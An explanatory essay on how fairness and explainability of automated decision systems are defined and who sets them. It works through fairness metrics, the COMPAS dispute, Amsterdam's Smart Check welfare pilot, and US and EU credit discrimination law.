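# Whether the meanings of fairness and explainability vary between societies and domains, and who should set them

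## What fairness and explanation can mean, and who claims to define them

Automated decision systems are computer programs that score, rank or select people, either replacing a human official or advising one. Lenders use them on loan applications, courts on defendants and employers on job candidates. In almost every field, people demand that the decisions be fair and that someone be able to explain them. Neither fairness nor explanation has a single meaning. The same decisions about the same people can be fair by one definition and unfair by another, and an explanation that helps an engineer repair a program may be useless to a person the program turned down. People can share the concept of fairness, which is the general idea, and still hold different conceptions of it, which are detailed accounts of what it requires. Whoever builds or audits a system has to choose one of these conceptions.

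### Measuring fairness between groups

Most of the technical literature defines fairness between groups. The groups usually differ in a protected characteristic, a trait such as race, sex or caste on which a given law forbids discrimination. A fairness measure is a formula that compares how a system treats these groups. One invented example is enough to show how different measures can give different results for the same system.

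An employer uses a program to screen two groups of 100 applicants each. Group A has 50 qualified people and group B has 20. A group's base rate is the share of its members who actually have the property the program tries to predict, so the base rates here are 50% and 20%. In each group, the program selects 80% of the qualified people and 10% of the unqualified. From group A it selects 40 qualified people and 5 unqualified ones, 45 in all. From group B it selects 16 qualified people and 8 unqualified ones, 24 in all.

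| Quantity | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | qualified ÷ all members | 50% | 20% |
| Selection rate | selected ÷ all members | 45% | 24% |
| True positive rate | qualified and selected ÷ qualified | 80% | 80% |
| False negative rate | qualified and rejected ÷ qualified | 20% | 20% |
| False positive rate | unqualified and selected ÷ unqualified | 10% | 10% |
| False positive share | unqualified and selected ÷ all members | 5% | 8% |
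| Reliability (positive predictive value) | qualified and selected ÷ selected | 89% | 67% |
| False discovery rate | unqualified and selected ÷ selected | 11% | 33% |

Some of these measures are easy to confuse. The false positive rate and the false positive share both count the unqualified people whom the program selects, 5 in group A and 8 in group B. The rate divides this count by the number of unqualified people in the group and is the same for both groups, while the share divides it by the total number of people in the group and is higher for group B. The word "positive" can also mislead, because it means only that the system selected someone, which could be for a fraud investigation as well as for a job.

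Researchers have proposed dozens of fairness measures, which the textbook chapter *Classification* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2023) reduces to essentially three families. The simplest is equal selection rates, also called demographic or statistical parity, which requires the system to select the same share of each group. The employer's program fails this test because it selects 45% of group A and 24% of group B. American employment law has long used a rough version of the measure as a warning sign for disparate impact, in which a neutral rule harms one group more without sufficient justification. Under the four-fifths rule of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency for discrimination at work, a selection rate below 80% of the most favoured group's rate counts as evidence of adverse impact (*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, 2026).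 The program falls below that threshold, since group B's rate is 53% of group A's.

People who think that every group has an equal claim to the jobs will like a measure that requires equal selection rates. Its weakness is that it ignores who gets selected within each group. *Classification* describes a hypothetical company that hires at the same rate from two groups but chooses carefully in one and carelessly in the other. The company satisfies the measure, but the people it chose carelessly do badly, and their group acquires a poor track record through no fault of its own.

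The second family, equal error rates, requires the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate in every group. The employer's program meets this requirement because qualified applicants face the same risk of rejection whichever group they come from, and unqualified applicants have the same chance of being accepted. Critics usually object that when base rates differ, even the best possible predictor will generally have unequal error rates, so equalizing them makes the predictor worse for somebody. Defenders answer that the measure at least shows who is harmed by the mistakes. The measure also depends on the record of who was qualified. If that record comes from past supervisors' biased ratings, equal error rates are weak evidence that the program is fair.

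The remaining criterion, equal reliability, requires that the same share of the people the program selects turn out to be qualified in each group. Here the shares are 89% for group A and 67% for the other group, so a manager who knew them would have a reason to trust the selected applicants from group A more. For systems that produce a score instead of a yes or no, the corresponding property is calibration, which means that in each group, about 70% of the people with a score of 70% should have the predicted property. *Classification* points out that ordinary machine learning often achieves this approximately without special effort, provided the program can detect group membership from the data. A company that promises equal reliability may therefore not need to change anything.

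Individual fairness, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2012, compares individuals rather than groups. It requires that similar people receive similar predictions. Even people who accept this requirement can disagree about who counts as similar for a given task.

### The COMPAS dispute and the impossibility result

These distinctions became famous through a dispute over COMPAS, a crime-prediction score that the company Northpointe sold to American courts and prison services. It draws on 137 questions, which defendants answer or officials fill in from criminal records, and race is not among them. In May 2016 *Machine Bias*, an investigation by the American news organisation ProPublica, reported that the score was biased against Black defendants. The reporters had obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. *How We Analyzed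 the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016) describes how the team compared each person's predicted risk category with whether they reoffended over the next two years. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the score had put 44.9% of the Black defendants and 23.5% of the white defendants in a higher-risk category. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28.0% of the Black defendants and 47.7% of the white defendants lower risk.

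Northpointe rejected the analysis and argued that its scores were reliable because defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate, whatever their race. In *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, three criminologists, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, sided with the company and called ProPublica's statistics faulty. Much of the dispute arose because the two sides meant different things by "fairness". Mulligan, Kroll and colleagues (2019), in *This Thing Called Fairness*, use the affair as their main example of how disciplines misunderstand each other, and attribute the rancour partly to a lack of clarity about how anyone was assessing fairness.

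Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, reanalysed 6,150 of the Broward defendants and found that both descriptions were accurate. COMPAS was roughly calibrated, and at the cut-offs that mattered it had equal reliability. It also had clearly unequal error rates. Chouldechova then showed that this was no coincidence. Write p for a group's base rate, TPR for the true positive rate and FPR for the false positive rate. Then

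reliability = (TPR × p) ÷ (TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p))

The numerator is the share of the group that the system selects correctly, and the denominator is the share it selects in total. If two groups have the same TPR and the same FPR, and neither rate is zero, reliability depends only on p and rises with it. So when base rates differ, a system that selects some people rightly and some wrongly cannot have both equal error rates and equal reliability. This result doesn't apply to a system that never selects an unqualified person, because everyone it selects is qualified in both groups. But the chance that a rejected person is qualified will still differ between the groups unless the system makes no mistakes.

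If the employer adjusts the program to raise group B's reliability to 89% while still finding 16 qualified people, the program can pick only 2 unqualified members of group B instead of 8. Group B's false positive rate then falls to 2.5% while group A's stays at 10%, so the change replaces the reliability gap with a gap in false positive rates.

In the Broward data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With those base rates, the equation shows that a score with equal reliability and equal false negative rates for both groups must have a false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. ProPublica reported a gap of about 1.9 times, so a large part of it was unavoidable for any score with those two properties. The gap can still do harm, because people who will not reoffend may lose their liberty over it. Chouldechova also shows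 how unequal error rates lead to unequal penalties where a high score brings a harsher sentence. The base rates may also mislead, because "reoffended" here means that the authorities brought a new charge within two years. If police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, some of the difference in base rates comes from policing.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores. They set three conditions. The score must be calibrated within each group, people who have the predicted property must get the same average score in both groups, and so must people who lack it. All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates. Even satisfying them approximately requires coming close to one of these two exceptions. The theorem applies however the scores are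 produced, so replacing a computer with a panel of human judges does not remove the constraint.

The discovery was partly a rediscovery. In the 1960s and 1970s psychologists who studied school and employment tests had proposed close relatives of all three families, and in 1971 Richard Darlington argued that four such criteria were incompatible except in degenerate cases. Later work has filled in the remaining pairs. Equal selection rates clash with equal error rates as well, and the reason fits on one line:

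selection rate = TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)

If a program has the same error rates in both groups, its selection rates match only if the base rates match or if its true positive rate equals its false positive rate, in which case it is no better than drawing lots. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) confirms that the conflict between equal error rates and equal selection rates disappears when base rates are equal. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) shows that even perfectly calibrated scores lose equal reliability across groups when a single cut-off turns them into decisions. Suppose everyone above the cut-off has a score of either 60% or 90%. If most of those selected from the first group have 90% and most from the second have 60%, the selected members of the first group will more often have the predicted property, even though the scores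 are calibrated in both groups.

The conflict between fairness criteria would disappear if base rates were equal. One suggestion is to remove the social causes that make them unequal, but that is well beyond the power of anyone setting a cut-off. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, consider a quicker route. The classic results treat people's behaviour as fixed, but taxpayers and drivers respond to the size of a fine. In their model, an institution first equalises the error rates and then adjusts the stakes until both groups behave alike, which removes the conflict. The same decision may then carry a heavier penalty for a member of one group than for a member of the other. Penn and Patty compare this to fines that rise with income but do not recommend it, and many people would consider it more clearly unjust than the original problem.

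*The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) proves that whenever the data of two groups differ at all, a system can pass every fairness test on a finite list and still fail some further test. The proof counts any difference between the groups' data as a potential violation, including differences that nobody would mind, so it shows less about real systems than its slogan suggests. It does show that even a long checklist cannot certify a system as fair unless someone decides which differences matter.

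### Explaining a system and explaining a decision

People judge a decision by more than its error rates. In *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness*, Lindermayr, Cerrato and colleagues (2026) borrow a scheme from social psychology that separates the justice of the outcome, of the procedure, and of the treatment a person receives along the way, which includes an adequate explanation. The formulas above cover the first and barely cover the others. Lindermayr and colleagues argue that a system can meet its formal criteria and still seem unjust to the people it affects. Their project is at an early stage and offers hypotheses more than findings, but COMPAS already illustrates their argument.

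A Wisconsin man convicted of stealing a lawnmower and some tools first heard of his risk score at his sentencing hearing in 2013. The prosecution and defence had agreed to a plea deal recommending a year in county jail, but the judge looked at the risk assessment, said it was about as bad as it could be, and imposed two years in state prison. The judge later cut the sentence to 18 months, after the score's creator testified that he had not designed it for sentencing. Northpointe, the company behind the score, treated its calculations as proprietary. It did give ProPublica the basics of the formula, including that education and employment count, which begins to explain how the system works but not why this defendant scored so high.

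An explanation of a decision gives the reasons a person got a particular result. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017), in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, distinguish it from an explanation of how a system works in general, and note that only the general explanation is possible before a decision is made. A lender could give either one without the other. It might publish its whole model and leave a refused applicant unsure why they were refused, or tell the applicant exactly which fact led to the refusal while keeping the model secret.

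The kind of explanation someone needs depends on its purpose. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, list three aims for the person affected by a decision: to understand it, to gather grounds for contesting it, and to learn what to change for a better result next time. Contesting a decision often means correcting the information behind it. An applicant who learns that the lender's file wrongly shows a bankruptcy can challenge the record without understanding how the model works.

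Engineers use explanations for debugging, to find out why a program behaves strangely, and this purpose has dominated in practice. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) studied how organisations used explanation methods and found that most deployments served the engineers who built the models, not the people the models affected. The study predates the wide use of chatbots, but it is a useful warning that a product described as "explainable" may be explainable only to its engineers.

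Explanations of single decisions take a few main forms, and the example of a hypothetical lender shows how differently they read. The lender gives one point for every £1,000 of yearly income and five points for every year in the current job, and it approves anyone with at least 60 points. An applicant who earns £40,000 and has been in the job for two years gets 50 points, so the lender refuses.

One form of explanation is a list of feature weights, which are numbers showing how much each fact contributed. Income supplied 40 of the 50 points and employment 10. The weights are exact for a formula this simple, but for a complex model, software has to estimate them afterwards. According to *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making in Europe's GDPR*, a commentary from the policy site Tech Policy Press, such estimates only approximate what the model did and may create misplaced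 trust. Even exact weights can mislead a lay reader, who might conclude from "income: 40" that income was the problem.

Under American credit law, the explanation is a short list of "principal reasons", the main factors that counted against the applicant. One method suggested in official guidance is to find the factors on which the applicant scores furthest below the average applicant. If the average applicant earns £42,000 and has eight years in the job, the applicant in this example scores 2 points below average on income and 30 below on length of employment. The notice would give "length of employment" as the reason, and the lender would not have to say how much longer would have been enough.

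A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the decision to change. In Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell's example, a lender refuses someone with an income of £30,000 but would have accepted them with £45,000. For the toy lender, two obvious candidates are that you would have got the loan with an income of £50,000, or with two more years in your job. Much of the appeal to companies is that such an explanation can leave the rest of the model secret.

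Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, argue that these last two forms serve different goals. Principal reasons justify the decision by telling people what the lender held against them, while counterfactuals offer advice. That advice is less reliable than it looks, because real actions rarely change only one fact. Suppose the applicant follows the advice about income by moving to a new job at £50,000. The years in the current job drop to zero, so the total is again 50 and the lender refuses again. Staying in the old job for one more year and getting a £5,000 raise would have brought the total to 60.

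Someone also has to decide which counterfactual to send. £10,000 and two years have no common scale, so there is no neutral way to say which is the smaller change. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several different counterfactuals. Barocas and colleagues reply that enough counterfactuals would eventually reveal the model, which the company wants to protect. They add that as long as disclosure is partial, the company chooses what the applicant hears. It may choose in the applicant's interest or in its own.

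### Three questions and four claimants

The mathematics does not determine which measure of fairness to use. Chouldechova writes that fairness "is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", and Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly decline to recommend how to resolve the conflicts they prove. The choice of a form of explanation also depends on whose purpose comes first. Arguments about these choices often conflate three questions.

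Statutes, technical documents, surveys and the records of public consultations can show whether definitions of fairness and explanation differ between countries, professions and fields such as lending or medicine. Evidence of disagreement cannot settle whether they should differ, because a difference may reflect a good local reason, a mistake, or the interests of whoever wrote the rule. A hospital and a bank might be right to use different measures, but two banks on either side of a border might find it harder to justify doing so.

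Mulligan and colleagues also ask "who decides on what conception of fairness to use?" Having the best definition doesn't give someone the authority to impose it. A regulator may be entitled to set a definition that a better-informed critic thinks is inferior, and the critic can accept the ruling while still disagreeing with the definition.

Four groups commonly claim a say in defining fairness and explanation. Experts, including statisticians, lawyers and ethicists, can explain what a measure implies and which measures are incompatible. Regulators and legislators have a legal mandate, and in democracies they answer to voters directly or indirectly. Companies build the systems, hold the data and often have to choose a definition before anyone else has considered the question. Affected people are those the system makes decisions about and others who bear the consequences, such as a defendant's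 family or the victim of a crime committed by a wrongly released defendant. They know how a decision affects people's lives, and they have the most to lose from a bad definition.

The company, public authorities, journalists, academics and defendants all had some part in the COMPAS dispute, though not an equal one. The company designed the score and later defended it using the measure of fairness on which it did well. Public authorities bought it, many before testing it rigorously. New York State began a pilot in 2001 and published its first full statistical evaluation in 2012, without examining racial differences. Journalists, who are not usually named among those who should define fairness, introduced the rival measure. Academics then proved that the two measures could not be reconciled. Defendants could rarely challenge their scores.

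## Welfare applications in Amsterdam: a city chooses a fairness measure

Amsterdam designed a system called Smart Check (*Slimme Check* in Dutch) to pick out welfare applications that needed a closer look. The city chose its fairness measure while the system was still in development, tested the system against that measure, and then let journalists check the results. The argument over COMPAS, by contrast, began after courts had been using the score for years.

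The Dutch national government used an algorithm to look for fraud in child care benefits and, over six years, wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in 2021. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by three news organisations, describes how Amsterdam tried to do better by following nearly every recommendation for responsible AI.

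### How Smart Check worked

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker reads the application and can send it to the city's investigators. The investigators may ask for bank statements, summon the applicant to a meeting or visit their home, sometimes unannounced, and this can delay the money. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. From 2019 the city worked on a program that would take over the caseworker's first reading. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, reject a larger share of those, and show less bias than its own staff. One internal document projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 residents spared from debt collection, since people who receive benefits in error have to pay them back.

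Smart Check used 15 features, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The city left out gender, nationality and age. It also tried to avoid proxies, which are facts, such as a postcode, that can indirectly reveal a person's background.

The city used an explainable boosting machine, a model that learns from past cases how much each value of each feature should raise or lower a total. It resembles the toy lender's points system, except that the data determine the points and a feature's contribution can rise and fall as its value increases. Because the model adds up the contributions, an official can see how much each fact added to or subtracted from the total. Smart Check turned the total into a risk score and labelled an application "investigation-worthy" if the score was above 0.56.

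Employees reviewed flagged applications rather than rejecting them automatically. According to *Researchworthiness*, the system's public entry in the city's Algorithm Register, one employee first checked whether a flagged application deserved investigation, a second investigated it, and a third made the decision.

The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations and their outcomes. Lighthouse Reports' technical account, *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, identifies two weaknesses in these data. The city admitted that labelling a case as investigation-worthy involved subjective judgement, so a model could learn the caseworkers' prejudices along with their expertise. The cases were also unrepresentative, because more than half carried the label, while caseworkers ordinarily flagged only about 7% of the people on benefits.

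### One model, four measures

Lighthouse Reports published the first model's results for applicants with and without Dutch nationality. Being selected is bad for the applicant here, so a higher figure on any line of the table is worse for the group.

| Measure | Formula | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Worse off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | flagged ÷ all applicants | 34.58% | 53.04% | Non-Dutch |
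| False discovery rate | wrongly flagged ÷ flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% | Dutch |
| False positive share | wrongly flagged ÷ all applicants | 13.70% | 17.68% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive rate | wrongly flagged ÷ applicants with nothing to investigate | 25.86% | 43.88% | Non-Dutch |

Out of every 1,000 Dutch applicants, the model flagged 346, of whom 137 had nothing that warranted investigation. Out of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, it flagged 530, 177 of them wrongly. A flag on a Dutch applicant was therefore more often a mistake, so the model would seem biased against the Dutch if judged only by its false discovery rate. By the other three measures, it seemed biased against non-Dutch applicants.

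The base rates can be calculated from the table. Both false positive measures count the same wrongly flagged people, so dividing the share by the rate gives the proportion of the group with nothing to investigate. For Dutch applicants this is 13.70 ÷ 25.86, or 53%, which leaves a base rate of 47%. For non-Dutch applicants it is 17.68 ÷ 43.88, or 40%, which leaves a base rate of 60%. Because the base rates differ, the impossibility result applies, and no imperfect model could have satisfied every measure. But the base rates measure how often city staff assigned a label that covers mistakes in an application as well as fraud. If staff applied the label more readily to non-Dutch applicants, part of the difference between 47% and 60% comes from how they assigned it.

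Confusing the two false positive measures makes the disparity look larger or smaller than it is. Lighthouse Reports defines both correctly but later uses the terms interchangeably. Its statement that people without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely to be wrongly selected compares the false positive shares, 17.68% and 13.70%. Among people with nothing to investigate, those without Dutch citizenship were 70% more likely to be flagged.

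### Why the city chose the false positive share

The City of Amsterdam's own guidance, *The Fairness Handbook* (2022), bases the choice of measure partly on whether a system's intervention helps people or punishes them. If a program hands out a subsidy, the harmful mistake is to miss someone who needs it. Fraud detection harms innocent people by accusing them, so for these systems the handbook recommends comparing false positives and offers the last three measures in the table as ways to do so.

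Amsterdam chose the false positive share because investigations burden people who have done nothing wrong, and it wanted to spread that burden evenly across groups. It rejected the false discovery rate because it thought that measure gave too much weight to the efficiency of the predictions and too little to their effect on vulnerable groups. The false positive share is also more practical, because a city can calculate it from the number of applicants and the outcomes of the flagged cases. Calculating the false positive rate requires knowing how many unflagged applications were in order, which a city seldom finds out because it does not investigate them.

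The city's measure disadvantages innocent applicants in the group with the higher base rate. If the city had reduced the share of all non-Dutch applicants who were wrongly flagged to 13.70%, the same as the Dutch share, the model would have been fair by the city's definition. But only 40.3% of non-Dutch applicants had nothing to investigate, so their false positive rate would have been 13.70 ÷ 40.3, or 34%, compared with 26% for the Dutch. An innocent non-Dutch applicant would still have been about 1.3 times as likely to be wrongly flagged as an innocent Dutch applicant. The city's measure makes sense if wrongful investigations are a burden that communities bear together, but the false positive rate is more useful to an applicant who wants to know whether honesty protects foreigners as well as it protects Dutch citizens.

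The measure also does not limit how many people the city wrongly investigates. It only compares groups with each other, so a model that wrongly flagged a third of every group would pass.

### Reweighting the data

In May 2022 the city ran the first model on applications from the previous year, and experts re-examined the ones it flagged. This had no consequences for the applicants. Besides the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, the team found that people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one. Men were 14% more likely to be wrongly flagged than women.

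The team tried to correct the bias by nationality with reweighting, a method that changes how much each past case counts in training. Among the cases labelled investigation-worthy, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. Among the cases without the label, it did the reverse. This weakened the link between non-Western nationality and the label, so the model was less likely to treat facts associated with non-Western nationality as signs that a case was worth investigating. On the old applications, Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same false positive share. The city did not try to correct the other gaps.

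The correction substantially widened the gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. Full-time parents had already been more likely than other people to be wrongly flagged, and the correction widened that gap too. Lighthouse Reports says that, mathematically, narrowing the gap in false positive rates must widen the gap in false discovery rates, selection rates or both. This overstates the impossibility result, which rules out closing all the gaps at once when base rates differ but does not rule out narrowing several of them together.

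The first model's own figures can illustrate this. It correctly flagged 209 of every 1,000 Dutch applicants, although about 470 had something to investigate. Imagine a more accurate model that correctly flags 300 of them and makes no additional mistakes. Imagine also that it wrongly flags 150 of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants instead of 177 and still finds everyone it found before. All four gaps then shrink:

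| Gap between the groups, in percentage points | First model | More accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 18.5 | 6.7 |
| False discovery rate | 6.3 | 1.6 |
| False positive share | 4.0 | 1.3 |
| False positive rate | 18.0 | 11.4 |

It is unclear whether anyone could have built such a model from Amsterdam's data. Changing the weights or the threshold without making the model more accurate leaves much less room for improvement, and the trade-off that Lighthouse Reports describes is common in those cases. But a city that believes every improvement must make something else worse may stop looking for better data.

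Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, objected to the whole approach. He wrote to officials that treating migrants equally on average would not guarantee equal treatment of migrant women, or of migrant women in particular postcodes, and that such biases would be hard to detect. The objection is sound, but it applies equally to decisions made by caseworkers.

### The Participation Council's advice

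By then, the Participation Council, an official advisory body of up to 15 welfare recipients and representatives of interest groups, had told the city to stop. The Smart Check team had presented its plans to the council in the autumn of 2021, explaining the data, the features and the analysis of bias. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member who had campaigned for women on welfare since the 1970s, recalled that the members distrusted the plan from the start and wanted to know whether it would work for or against them.

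In March 2022, after two more meetings, the Council advised the city to end the experiment because it affected citizens' fundamental rights. The City of Amsterdam's own account lists three objections:

- Features such as year of birth were discriminatory, because the city should not treat a person's age as a sign of likely fraud.
- Processing so much personal data was disproportionate. The Council put the share of fraudulent applications at only about 3%.
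- The city was using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control.

The city acted on the first objection by removing age and other features that might discriminate, and by reducing the number of features overall. It also says it took more care to show that it was using personal data responsibly. It did not accept the advice to stop. Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, doubted that the Council would ever have agreed, and spoke of too much emotion and a fear of another scandal.

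That answer does not address the second and third objections, which no fairness measure could have met. Someone who thinks the city shouldn't score all applicants to find a few fraudsters would still object if wrongful investigations were spread evenly. The complaint about democratic control also proved justified. Members of the elected city council learned of the project only in March 2023, the month officials had planned to start the pilot. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, felt that officials were informing the council rather than asking it to decide.

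The city had a case for continuing. Its team had run the same bias test on the caseworkers, which few governments do, and found that the caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Abandoning Smart Check would leave those biases in place. In internal tests, the reweighted model was 20% more accurate than the caseworkers. According to the Algorithm Register entry, the model treated groups more equally than existing practice on almost every sensitive characteristic, and would spare people needless investigations and catch errors before they turned into debts. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte had all approved the project.

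Those arguments depended on results from old applications, so a trial on new ones was a reasonable test for anyone who accepted scoring applicants at all. Van der Vliet did not accept it, and the finding about caseworkers did not change her mind. She told the journalists that the Council had always said the existing system discriminated.

### The pilot and the decision to stop

The city says the pilot ran from April to August 2023, while Lighthouse Reports says it began in June. Smart Check now scored real applications, and a flag could lead to an investigation. It processed 1,582 applications and flagged 408, about a quarter.

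The bias returned in the opposite direction. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely than non-Dutch ones. Lighthouse Reports could not fully explain the reversal, but it found a likely reason for the high number of flags. The city had trained the model on data in which more than half the cases deserved investigation, so a threshold of 0.56 was too low for ordinary applicants. Raising the threshold would have reduced the number of flags but might not have removed the new bias.

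Chance may explain some of the gap. Suppose that half of the 408 flags were wrong and that equal numbers of men and women applied. A 22% difference would then mean about 112 wrongly flagged women and 92 wrongly flagged men. Even if the model treated the sexes identically, a gap at least that large would appear in roughly one in seven such pilots. The city likewise called the bias analysis inconclusive in its final evaluation. The pilot was too small to show that the model was fair, and probably too small to prove that it discriminated against women.

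The two sides also disagree about whether Smart Check worked. The City of Amsterdam reports that the model appeared to do better than the old method and produced fewer false positives. Lighthouse Reports found that investigations mostly increased, while the chance that an investigation would find something barely changed. It says the city has no current comparison because the model completely replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, but the Pulitzer Center article describes a human reviewing each application alongside the model. Supporting the city's claim would require comparing the model with caseworkers on the same applications, and no such comparison exists if Lighthouse Reports is right. Lighthouse Reports' analysis is also limited because privacy law obliged it to rely on totals calculated by the city, which could not reproduce all of its earlier figures.

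De Koning and others on the team wanted about 12 more months to test and improve the model. In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city executive responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot because the city could not rule out discrimination with certainty. The city council agreed the following April. The city put the cost at roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

Çapkurt (2025), in *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering op basis van de AVG*, a Dutch law article on protection against risk profiling, points out that nobody can rule out bias with certainty. Çapkurt argues for asking instead how much bias is acceptable and how to minimize it. Amsterdam had chosen what to measure, but when the pilot ended, the city judged the result by a standard of certainty that no system can meet. *The Fairness Handbook* had advised setting thresholds for each measure together with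 stakeholders. The caseworkers who took the task back did not have to meet that standard of certainty, although the city's own analysis had found them biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, called the outcome "a decision to go back to the analog process", including its biases. The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare work and has postponed it several times.

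### What applicants could learn

An interpretable model should make decisions easier to explain, and Smart Check did so for officials. Employees who reviewed flagged applications worked through a flow chart of six questions. One was whether the three most important data points behind the flag clearly suggested that something was wrong. Others concerned the applicant's income and assets, residence status and housing. The city wanted employees to question the score rather than look for evidence to confirm it, and an employee who knows why the model flagged someone can see when the reason is poor.

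Applicants received a different kind of information. The application form told them that the city was using an algorithm and let them refuse to have their data processed by it, which nobody did. The public register gave a general explanation of the system, including the kinds of data the model used. Çapkurt found it unclear from the published documents whether the city told people why the model had flagged their applications. Under the case law of the Central Appeals Tribunal, the highest Dutch court for social security, an authority must be able to tell a citizen why it subjected them to an extra check. Çapkurt therefore could not say with certainty that Smart Check respected the right to private life.

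The city could have explained the decision by sending each flagged applicant the three data points it already gave its staff, much as an American lender sends its principal reasons. An applicant who learned that an outdated address had raised the score could have corrected the address before an investigator called. But the applicant still would not have learned why having several addresses should count as suspicious, which was closer to what the Participation Council had disputed.

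The employees' freedom to disregard the score may also have weakened the applicants' legal position. EU data protection law gives people a right to information about the logic of decisions based solely on automated processing. Çapkurt concludes that Smart Check's flags probably did not count as such decisions because staff could overrule them. In March 2025 the Dutch parliament requested a duty to inform citizens that would cover cases like this. A letter from the interior ministry summarises the motion (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*, 2025). Under the motion, the government would always tell citizens when a fully or partly automated risk selection has led to a decision about them, and how they can object or complain. The request, as summarised in the letter, does not include telling them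 which facts led to their selection.

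## Consumer credit: different rules in the United States and the European Union

Amsterdam's welfare applicants had no clear way to learn which facts had made the city flag them. People refused credit in the United States have had a right to such information since the 1970s, and in 2025 the EU's highest court confirmed that people in the EU have one too. Lenders in both places use credit scores to predict who will repay, so credit shows how much the meanings of fairness and explanation can depend on the legal system. The two systems have recently grown further apart on fairness, because since July 2026 American credit rules no longer treat a neutral lending policy as discrimination because of its effects, though EU law still can.

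### A neutral rule that refuses more women

The toy lender described earlier scores applicants on yearly income and years in their current job. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply. The lender approves 60 of the men and 40 of the women, mainly because more of the women have recently returned to work after having children and have spent less time in their current jobs. Of the 100 people who get a loan, 5 fail to repay it.

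Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. The lender would be doing this if it took ten points off every woman's score. It would also be doing this if its managers had picked the job-length rule because they knew it would keep women out, using job length as a stand-in for sex.

Disparate impact does not require a motive. Under the test that American credit rules described until July 2026, a neutral practice that fell disproportionately on one group could be unlawful unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet as well by less unequal means. The gap between 60 and 40 approvals would not settle the case, because the lender could answer that people who stay in their jobs are more likely to repay. A refused woman's lawyers might then show that counting all years in work over the past decade, instead of years in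 the current job, would approve 55 men and 45 women, again with 5 defaults. The lender would then probably lose, because its formula turns women away without making the loans any safer. If every alternative led to more defaults, the lender could keep its formula and its unequal approval rates, so disparate impact is a looser requirement than equal selection rates.

| What the lender does | US credit rules until July 2026 | US credit rules since July 2026 | EU law on sex discrimination |
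|---|---|---|---|
| Takes points off women | Unlawful | Unlawful | Unlawful |
| Adopts the job-length rule in order to refuse women | Unlawful | Unlawful | Unlawful |
| Adopts it for business reasons, though an equally good formula refuses fewer women | Unlawful | Lawful | Unlawful |
| Adopts it for business reasons, and no other formula works as well | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful if the rule is appropriate and necessary |

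### How the American regulator read the statute

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 banned discrimination in lending on the basis of sex or marital status, and in 1976 Congress added race, religion, national origin, age and some other grounds. The detailed rules are in Regulation B, which the Federal Reserve Board first wrote and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) took over in 2011. From 1977 the regulation stated that Congress had intended an "effects test", the credit industry's name for disparate impact. The CFPB's final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), published on 22 April 2026, replaces that statement with its opposite. Neutral criteria now violate the regulation only if someone designs or applies them as proxies to intentionally favour or harm people with a protected characteristic.

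The bureau argues mainly from the wording of the credit statute. In *Inclusive Communities*, a 2015 housing case, the Supreme Court held that a discrimination statute covers disparate impact when its text refers to the consequences of actions as well as the actor's mindset, and when this reading fits the statute's purpose. The Fair Housing Act forbids people to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race, and a policy can make homes unavailable regardless of intent. The credit statute forbids a lender to "discriminate against any applicant" based on the listed characteristics. The bureau found no reference to effects in those words or anywhere else in the statute.

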